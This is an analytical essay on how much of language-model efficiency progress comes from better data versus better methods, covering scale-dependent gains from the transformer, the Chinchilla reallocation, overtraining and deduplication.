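Byrnes does give a rough figure for one case. Nanochat, a small open-source training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down as follows:

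| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Fuller use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold gain in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, and data accounts for 3 of the 5.3 doublings. Byrnes chose the factors to show that the total was plausible and did not measure them, so the eightfold gain from data is a guess. The total is more informative, and it is far below the ten-million-fold gain that a tenfold annual rate would produce. It may understate the gain, however, because GPT-2's performance is now an easy target.

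A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that such tallies leave out too much. The commenter listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that the Muon optimizer alone gives about a twofold gain. Byrnes first estimated the total gain from methods at three- to fivefold, then raised the estimate to tenfold after the discussion. The objection also applies to Ho's argument, because many small improvements can multiply into a large one without making two models look very different. For example, fifteen independent gains of 20 percent would multiply to about a 15-fold gain.

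The same commenter offered Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, as evidence of large gains that published methods don't explain. Gopher matches two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replied that the explanation could just as well be data, since Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books. Unpublished improvements in training would also explain the result. Nobody has ruled out the alternatives to data, so Gopher's advantage is not evidence that data was responsible.

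Another objection is that published estimates leave little room for gains from data. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trace a factor of 6,930 to specific changes in method, which leaves a factor of about 3.2 for data selection and everything else. If these figures are right, data contributed at most about a threefold gain in eleven years. That would be a serious problem for a claim about loss on a standard text, but Millidge's claim concerns benchmarks, where better data should help more, so the figures and the claim could both be right.

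In a statistical study of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) find that higher training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier. This counts against the view that data, rather than compute, drives progress in the most capable models. It has less bearing on how to divide the remaining efficiency gains between data and algorithms. Those gains matter more below the frontier, where they find that developers' private techniques and progress shared across the industry substantially reduce the compute needed for a given score. Their analysis groups together whatever developers share at a given date and does not separate better training text from better methods.

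### What a data-driven past implies for future progress

People who think most of the gain comes from data often infer that progress could slow, because selecting better data from one web archive draws on a finite supply. Patel and Han argue in *pretraining progress is mostly data* that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data cannot add to that supply, though they say they have no particular reason to expect this.

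Millidge instead infers from the money spent on experts that models still lack people's general ability to learn, since they need so much tailored material. Developers now pay specialists to demonstrate their reasoning one subject at a time and build replicas of popular websites in which models can practise. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, which programmers built by writing down specialists' knowledge as rules. Because of this gap in ability, Millidge now expects human-level AI slightly later, but does not predict that all progress will slow, because new optimizers and architectures may contribute more as the easy gains from data run out.

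One reply is that developers already make new data in very large amounts. The American company Arcee used a mixture of 20 trillion tokens for its Trinity Large model. Its partner DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them with methods based on rephrasing web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). These figures show that developers can produce synthetic text in the quantities that large models need, but they don't show how much such text adds to the pages it rephrases.

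Ryan Greenblatt, whose comment Patel and Han report, replies instead that many past improvements in corpora are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of data and keeping whatever works best. If AI systems take over this work, a history of gains from data could point to faster progress. However, the tests would have to be large enough to be reliable, because a selection that suits a small model may not suit a large one. Faster testing would also use up a fixed stock of data sooner, unless the systems created new data.

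The most detailed reply is *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. An intelligence explosion here is a feedback loop in which AI systems automate AI research and keep improving their own software without much more hardware. Forethought argues that this loop doesn't need an ever-larger corpus, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment and software progress reduces the amount they need. But it accepts that much of the measured "algorithmic" progress may come from better data, in which case data quality has to keep rising for the loop to continue at the forecast pace.

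Forethought expects training data to become harder to improve at what it calls the human-quality ceiling. Filters and expert demonstrations have so far brought the data closer to the level of the best human work. Beyond that level there is no better data to collect, so AI systems will have to create it. They could do so by thinking longer about each example, or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A second difficulty is that today's models learned current research techniques from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and no such library will exist for techniques that AI systems invent themselves.

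Forethought expects these obstacles to slow the loop without stopping it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. It reasons that they make every step harder by about the same proportion, so if each step would otherwise have taken less time than the one before, it still will. This holds only if that proportion stays constant. If improving data becomes harder the further it rises above the human level, later steps could take longer than earlier ones.

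Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects longer delays. He told Transformer that much of the data needed to master AI research does not exist yet, because it depends on experts' unwritten knowledge or on studies nobody has run. For instance, filming every employee at a chip factory would take months, and the first attempt would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI laboratories, says a shortage of human experts limits how fast it can work. Despite the title of its piece, Forethought also agrees that a lack of suitable data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and is confident mainly about what happens afterwards.

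## The view that a few methods whose gains grow with scale explain most of it

Better data is one explanation for why software progress looks too fast for the number of new methods. Another is that developers adopted a few methods whose advantage grew as they trained with more compute. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the older LSTM at the compute levels of 2018, and 10N times as efficient at those of 2025. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then built larger models without changing their algorithms, their efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise tenfold by 2025.

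The main evidence for this view comes from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, published in November 2025 and revised a year later. The revision lowered the total gain they could account for from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. The older total still appears in some places, for example in their ICML 2026 abstract.

### Small gains in small models

The study began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. Gundlach and colleagues started from a small modern transformer and put older parts back one at a time. For example, they replaced SwiGLU with an earlier activation function, and rotary position encoding with the original transformer's fixed sine-wave encoding. They also reversed changes to the normalization, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. For each altered model, they measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same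 loss.

No single change gave a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, and most gave far less. Adam, an optimizer that sets a separate step size for every parameter, gave one of the larger gains, at about twofold. Going all the way from an LSTM to the modern transformer was equivalent to a 7.9-fold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then took estimates from the literature for improvements they had not tested: factors of about 2 for mixtures of experts, at most 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for tokenizers. Multiplying all the factors gives 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate was 22,000, almost 300 times as large. Even 76 may be too high, since gains measured separately tend to overlap.

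### Curves with different slopes

The ablations measured each method's value only in very small training runs. To see how it changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes: a standard LSTM, a "Retro" transformer with the newer components reversed, and the modern transformer. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 11 million. The team trained every model on samples of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, so that no run would stop before reaching its most efficient point. They then subtracted 1.9 from every loss, treating this as the part no model could remove, and fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget.

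The lines for the two transformers were almost parallel. So were the lines for a transformer trained with Adam and one trained with plain gradient descent, an older and simpler optimizer. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly than the other models' losses. According to the first version of the study, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

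A difference in slope has a large effect on the compute-equivalent gain. Write the removable part of the loss as aC^(−p) for the LSTM and bC^(−q) for the transformer. An LSTM with compute C′ matches a transformer with compute C when aC′^(−p) = bC^(−q), which gives

C′/C = (a/b)^(1/p) · C^(q/p − 1).

If the exponents p and q are equal, C drops out of the right-hand side and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the gain rises as a power of compute, without limit. Gundlach and colleagues report an exponent of 0.094 for their transformer. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 (an invented value), the gain would grow as C^0.34, or 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

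### The accounting at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier of 2023. The table works out each change's share of the total in doublings of compute:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
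| All together | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The two gains that grow with scale make up 88 percent of the total. Chinchilla rebalancing means training on more tokens per parameter than Kaplan and colleagues recommended in their 2020 scaling laws. The last group consists of the small transformer improvements and mixtures of experts.

The figure of 352 is an adjusted extrapolation. The LSTMs and transformers in the scaling runs both had a good ratio of tokens to parameters, and the extrapolated gain between them is about 1,300-fold. Developers between 2020 and 2022 used the Kaplan ratio, which wasted part of the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the waste at 3.7-fold and divided the 1,300 by that to get 352. The rebalancing therefore splits the gain between two dates without increasing the total.

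Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, up from 3.2 in the first version. The explained part is still 81 percent of the gain when measured in doublings.

The remaining factor of 6.5 depends on the estimated halving time and the period covered, so it should not be treated as a measured quantity. An eight-month halving time produces a gain of 22,000 in a little under ten years. If the true halving time were just under ten months, which is well within the interval that Ho and colleagues published, the gain over the same period would be about 3,360 and there would be no remainder. The two totals also cover different periods. Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000 for 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues compare it with their own total for 2012 to 2023. Halving every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000, leaving a factor of 28 unexplained.

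The remainder also depends on the choice of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which lies on a trend line through notable models but is well below the largest runs of the time. Chinchilla had already used about 45 times as much in 2022. In the first version of the study, moving the endpoint from 2023 to 2025 raised the total from 6,930 to 21,400.

### Agreement on the total, disagreement on the transformer

The two studies estimate roughly similar total gains but very different gains from the transformer. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at about 10-fold, compared with 352-fold in the revised accounting. In their fit, the transformer's advantage hardly depends on scale. The first version of their paper gives 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. If the advantage actually grew with compute, their formula could capture that growth only in its yearly trend, where it would look like a steady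 supply of new ideas.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts that the fit made this error. The dataset includes models of many sizes from each year after 2018, so if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the fit should have found no progress. The argument is right in principle, but compute and publication date rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate in the data. Ho and colleagues tried formulas with varying scaling exponents, and these predicted the losses nearly as well as the formula they chose, so their data are compatible with either account.

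Estimates based on benchmarks have usually made the same simplification. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute and assumes that progress raises the line without changing its slope. An appendix notes that progress could also make the line steeper, and leaves the question to future work because few models share the same software but differ greatly in scale.

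### What the study can show about data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. The factor of 3 in their small-scale tally comes from DataComp-LM, a comparison of web corpora, and they considered it too uncertain to include in the 3,360. They name data selection as one possible source of the remainder, along with better tokenizers and a long tail of small innovations. Applying the full factor of 3 would reduce the remainder from 6.5 to about 2.2.

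One of the coauthors replied publicly that they do not claim data must account for the gains the methods leave unexplained, as some readers had inferred, and that their framework concerns loss, not capabilities in general. Part of this gap could instead come from underestimating the gain from mixtures of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research that puts this gain at about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and rising with compute, whereas the accounting uses a constant 2. Using the 7-fold figure would by itself reduce the remainder to about 1.9, with no contribution from data.

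A more basic problem is that loss measured within one corpus cannot show a data gain. The team trained every model in the scaling runs on C4 and tested it on held-out text from C4. Since the corpus was always the same, any difference in loss had to come from the model recipe. The experiments therefore measure method gains cleanly, but they would have produced the same numbers whether better data was worth nothing or a factor of a thousand.

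Changing the corpus would not have solved the problem as long as loss remained the measure. If a team trained one model on C4 and another, with the same recipe and compute, on textbooks, the second might well have the higher loss on C4, because it would have seen few of the product descriptions and forum posts that C4 contains. The textbooks would then appear to be worse training data, even if the model trained on them answered many more science questions. Testing each model on held-out text from its own corpus would not make the losses comparable, because some kinds of text are easier to predict.

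The 22,000-fold estimate differs slightly in that it could include some of the benefit of better data, because developers changed their training corpora while the test texts stayed the same. Byrnes expects that part to be small. Both numbers in the comparison mostly measure how efficiently models learn to predict ordinary prose, and neither puts a limit on the benchmark gains from better data.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

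The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means extending the fitted line by more than five orders of magnitude. In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the strength of the scale dependence might change with scale.

Small errors in the slopes have large effects over such a range. With exponents of 0.094 and 0.070, the transformer's advantage grows 52-fold between 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075 instead, the advantage would grow only 18-fold. The Kaplan scaling laws contained a similar error. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced it partly to the small size of the models and to leaving out the embedding parameters, the table that gives the model a list of numbers for every token. In the smallest models of the new study, this table covers 50,257 tokens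 and takes up nearly all of the 1.6 million parameters.

Some independent estimates suggest the extrapolation is at least reasonable over shorter distances. The first version of the study estimated the transformer's advantage at 91-fold for the compute used in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also compare their figure with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but Ho and colleagues were citing an earlier experiment on machine translation. No similar check exists near 10²² FLOP, because nobody has trained a standard LSTM at that scale.

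The LSTM's settings are another source of doubt. The team tuned the learning rate with equal effort for all three kinds of model, and they helped the LSTM by switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. However, they took most other settings from a 2017 study of LSTMs with 10 million parameters and used a single layer throughout. One layer did better than two at the smallest and largest sizes they tried, but that may not hold for a network thousands of times larger. They also passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have kept the LSTM from learning longer patterns. On the other hand, all the models read passages of just 128 tokens, and longer passages would probably have favored the transformer.

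Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. They cite a precedent from optimizers, where researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until later work found settings that made it perform nearly as well. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

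Later recurrent networks do much better than the one in the study. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, reaches a lower training loss than transformers for the same compute. This is consistent with the measured gap, since Gundlach and colleagues deliberately chose a design that was available in 2012. It suggests that the old LSTM scaled poorly because of particular features of its design, and that architectures other than the transformer can avoid them.

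These doubts affect the size of the transformer's gain much more than its direction. The gap between the LSTM and the transformer widened within the range the team tested, which is enough to show that a single multiplier cannot describe it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats this point as conclusively established. Whether the gain at 2023 compute was 300-fold or 3,000-fold remains open.

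### The choice of reference

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more and more compute. The developer's efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero. Both calculations are correct, but extending the 63 percent trend means predicting an ever larger advantage over a design that nobody uses.

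Holding compute fixed removes part of this effect. Using the first version's figures, Forethought finds that efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers from 2017 to 2025, but would have risen 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer. With compute fixed, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

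The distortion is much smaller over short periods than when an LSTM baseline is carried across eleven years, which is close to the worst case. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gain appears to be a factor of about 3.3. To exclude the effect of extra compute, the company could train a model with its 2026 algorithms on the 2025 compute budget. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their models with recent ones, in which case growing compute inflates their estimates only a little.

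Even the fixed-compute figure may not show how fast methods would have improved if compute had stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were looking for them. Researchers expected bigger training runs, so a method that helped only small models had little value. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for other methods and found them. The historical record can't settle this, because compute grew throughout the period.

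The choice of reference model also affects how the credit divides between methods and data. Measured against an LSTM, the switch to the transformer accounts for far more of the gain than anything else. Millidge's examples and Patel and Han's comparison of 2019 and 2025 training both start from transformers. From that starting point, the factor of 352 for the switch drops out of the 2023 accounting, and the other two entries multiply to about 10. A data gain of the size that Patel and Han measured, 12-fold on benchmarks, would be slightly larger than that product but negligible beside the total that includes the switch.

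## Whether the Chinchilla reallocation is an algorithmic gain

The Chinchilla rebalancing is the largest entry after the transformer in the 2023 accounting by Gundlach and colleagues, at a factor of 3.7. They count it as an algorithmic improvement. But developers got this gain by making their models smaller and training them on more text, so it could also count as a gain from data. The size of the gain is less certain than the single figure suggests, and is partly connected to the question of how to classify it.

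### Two rules for the same budget

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Large models of the next two years roughly followed this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher ranged from 175 to 280 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

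Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training tokens should grow about equally, each by a factor of 3.2 for ten times the compute. They estimated this in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes on each of nine fixed compute budgets and noted which size had the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the scaling law to all the results. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively.

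### Deriving the best split

The scaling law gives the best split directly. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B · (6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

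N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. If β is smaller than α, as in the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, the best ratio rises slowly with compute.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla on roughly Gopher's budget. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give these values for the two models:

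| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, 6ND (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for model size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher's penalty for limited data is almost five times its penalty for limited model size. Chinchilla has a somewhat larger size penalty in exchange for a much smaller data penalty.

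At Gopher's ratio of 1.07 tokens per parameter, the model and its training set would both have to grow by a factor of 2.04, to 571 billion parameters and 612 billion tokens, for the predicted loss to fall to 1.937. That would take 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.2 times Gopher's compute. By the 6ND formula, Chinchilla used 17 percent more compute than Gopher, so the compute-equivalent gain measured against Chinchilla's budget is 3.6.

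This figure depends heavily on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the law again. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had noticeably worsened the published fit, and that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best solution. Their own constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The same calculation with each set of constants gives:

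| Constants | Predicted loss, Gopher | Predicted loss, Chinchilla | Gain from the new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.993 | 1.937 | 3.6 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.967 | 1.921 | 3.0 |
| Refitted | 2.000 | 1.974 | 2.0 |

The refit lowers Gopher's data penalty from 0.251 to 0.132, so more text could reduce its loss by less. The refit is also more believable. Its constants imply an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the unrounded original constants imply about 70, which contradicts the other two methods used by Hoffmann and colleagues.

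The estimated gain also depends on the form of the scaling law. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 12.5 to 1,600 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and found that adding the two penalties left an error about three times as large as combining them so that the larger one dominates. *Skaling* (2026) also reports that a coupled law like this usually predicts held-out runs better than the additive one. If the formula from Huang and colleagues held for Gopher and Chinchilla, the gain would be only 1.6. But Gopher is about a thousand times larger than the largest model in their fit, so the 1.6 figure shows how uncertain the gain is and is not a better estimate of it.

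The scores of the real models at least confirm the direction. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0, and 65.1 against 54.4 on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split, because Hoffmann and colleagues also switched the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, slightly modified the tokenizer and changed the mix of data sources.

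### Why the earlier rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had gone wrong by using one learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length. Two later studies rejected this explanation and found others. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one feature at a time. The table shows how the exponent for model size changed on RefinedWeb, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl:

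| Training and analysis | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan setup reproduced | 0.84 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Batch size, learning rate and an optimizer setting tuned to model size | 0.50 |

In their 2020 compute estimate, Kaplan and colleagues omitted the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The omission makes little difference for a large model but misses roughly 90 percent of the total compute for the smallest ones. Their warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. These models needed extra tokens to get past it, so the best number of tokens appeared to grow very little as compute budgets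 increased. The batch size, the number of tokens processed between parameter updates, was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final value of 0.50 came from runs whose learning rate did not decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes used in 2020. When they left out the embedding parameters, as Kaplan's team had, the exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five very small models and got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings. Porian and colleagues give counting a smaller role, perhaps because they set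 out to explain a different number. Kaplan and colleagues had first measured 0.88 and reached 0.73 only after correcting for batch size.

None of these causes involves the quality or kind of text. Porian and colleagues repeated the experiment on OpenWebText2, a corpus of pages linked from Reddit, and ended at 0.52. Hoffmann and colleagues also found roughly equal growth on C4 and on computer code. The error in 2020 came from the experimental method used on small models and was then extended to large ones.

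### What the published estimates measure

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.75-fold for models of GPT-2's scale and 4-fold at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. They took the lowest loss that Kaplan's law predicts for a given compute budget and calculated how much compute would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law. This treats the two losses as comparable, although the Kaplan and Chinchilla teams used different corpora and tokenizers.

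Gundlach and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming the Chinchilla law is true and applying it to the model sizes that Kaplan's rule gives. At their 2023 reference point of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, and they calculate a gain of 3.7. With the refitted constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4.

The gain from their formula rises steeply with compute. It is about 14 at Chinchilla's budget, because Kaplan's rule would call for a model of some 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens at that budget. At PaLM's budget it is about 26, compared with the 4 that Ho and colleagues report. Nobody trained models with so many parameters on so few tokens. Kaplan and colleagues observed that hardware limits usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than the rule implies, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge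 they don't know which rule many developers followed.

Actual models give a better estimate of the gain from the correction. Under the original rounded constants, the best split would have matched GPT-3 with 3.0 times less compute and PaLM with 3.6 times less. The refitted constants would lower both figures, so a gain of 2 to 4 times is reasonable for the large models of 2020 to 2022. The double-digit figures describe a policy that was never put into practice.

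### The case for each column

Chinchilla supports the view that the reallocation was an algorithmic gain. It trained on MassiveText, the same corpus as Gopher, but Hoffmann and colleagues used a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Anyone with a large enough corpus could have applied the rule in 2020, and choosing the model size is as much a part of the training program as choosing the learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues include the allocation between data and parameters in their definition of an algorithm.

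The argument for counting the reallocation as a data gain is that developers can't follow the rule without enough text. If a developer has 300 billion distinct tokens, uses each one once and uses Gopher's full compute budget, the formula C = 6ND fixes the model size at 280 billion parameters. A developer limited to the 23 billion tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used would have to repeat them 61 times to train Chinchilla. Larger models need much more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion.

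Both arguments are correct, because the rule and the text are complements. The table shows the gain in doublings of compute for the four possible combinations, using the factor of 3.6 and assuming that developers do not repeat text:

| Distinct text available | Old split | New split |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | 0 | Not possible |
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 0 | 1.8 |

A developer gains nothing from extra text under the old split, which leaves most of it unused, or from the new rule without the extra text. Whichever is added second therefore gets all the credit, and the Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, gives each 0.9 doublings. The new rule depends less on extra text if text can be repeated, since a developer could also train the smaller model on 300 billion tokens almost five times over and get part of the benefit.

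The gain from Gopher to Chinchilla counts as an improvement in methods because the text needed to follow the Chinchilla rule was available before the rule was known. That attribution doesn't hold in every case. A developer who already knew the rule but lacked the text to follow it would get the whole gain from a larger corpus.

### How different accounts record it

Anson Ho's definition of software progress includes the full gain without requiring anyone to divide it between methods and data.

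The statistical fit that Ho and colleagues published in 2024 is harder to interpret. N and D enter their formula separately, so the formula can in principle predict Chinchilla's advantage from its size and token count alone. The improvement would then count as scaling, and the paper's main estimate of algorithmic progress would exclude the reallocation, even though the paper discusses it as an algorithmic improvement.

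In practice, some of the gain from reallocation probably does enter the yearly trend. The exponents in the paper's first version, 0.068 and 0.040, are far below those of Hoffmann and colleagues, so going from Gopher to Chinchilla raises the size penalty by only 10 percent and lowers the data penalty by only 6 percent. If the data penalty starts at less than 1.65 times the size penalty, the formula predicts that Chinchilla is no better than Gopher, so the yearly trend has to account for Chinchilla's actual advantage.

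Controlled experiments can avoid the question by finding the best model size for each condition separately. When a team compares an old corpus with a new one this way, both sets of runs already divide compute well between model size and training data, so the difference between them includes no gain from reallocation. The same holds for a comparison of two optimizers. A history that combines such results and starts from a real 2020 model therefore needs to count reallocation separately, or the gains it lists will fall short of the total by a factor of 2 to 4.

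Retuning the split between model size and training tokens works only if each corpus has enough text for its best split. If the old corpus is too small, the best available model for it will be larger than it should be or will train on repeated text. Part of the difference should then count as a gain from data quantity.

### When better text changes the best split

Retuning also matters because the best split between model size and training tokens depends on the corpus. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, which found that higher-quality data favors fewer tokens per parameter. A developer with better text should then put more of a given compute budget into model size.

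The scaling law provides a possible explanation. If better text lowers the constant B, the data penalty shrinks and reducing the size penalty matters more. With the refitted constants, reducing B by a quarter lowers the best ratio at Chinchilla's compute budget from about 18 tokens per parameter to 8.

Experiments that compare corpora at a fixed ratio train the better corpus at the wrong model size, but if the shift in the best ratio is moderate, they underestimate the data gain only slightly, because the loss changes very little near the best split. In this example, the better text gives a gain of about 2.1 at the old model size and 2.2 after retuning. The error is much larger when the ratio is as far from the best as Gopher's.

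### Models trained far past the best split

Most developers have since deliberately trained on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this overtraining produces small models that are cheap to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that the case for overtraining is even stronger when users have the model attempt each problem repeatedly.

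Huang and colleagues collected parameter and token counts for 257 base models. Among the ordinary dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, 52 times Chinchilla's ratio of 20. Larger models have lower ratios. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists 214 for Llama 3 70B in 2024 and 438 for the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio for models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. For mixtures of experts, that figure counts only active parameters. Kimi K2, released in 2025, trained on 484 tokens per active parameter but only 15.5 per total parameter, so whether it counts as overtrained depends on which parameters are counted.

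Overtraining lowers measured training efficiency. A model with 5 billion parameters trained on 5.2 trillion tokens is at the median ratio. A larger model trained on fewer tokens would reach the same loss with 1.7 times less compute under the original rounded constants, or 3.7 times less under the refitted ones. Both figures extrapolate to about ten times as many tokens as the longest runs used in the fits, but even the smaller one is a substantial loss of efficiency. When released models are compared by training compute alone, a developer's decision to make a model cheaper to run can look like a decline in software quality and hide gains from better methods or text.

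The same decision requires much more text. At the median ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model trains on about 7.3 trillion tokens, five times as many as Chinchilla, despite being a tenth of the size.

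## How repetition and deduplication change the amount of effective data

A model that processes 7.3 trillion tokens may have learned from far less distinct text, because developers often run several epochs over a corpus and the corpus itself contains copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appears 61,036 times in C4, the cleaned collection of web pages.

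### Finding and removing copies

Most copied text on the web is only a partial match between pages. Two pages may share a passage, or they may use the same template with different names filled in. Lee and colleagues built a tool for each case.

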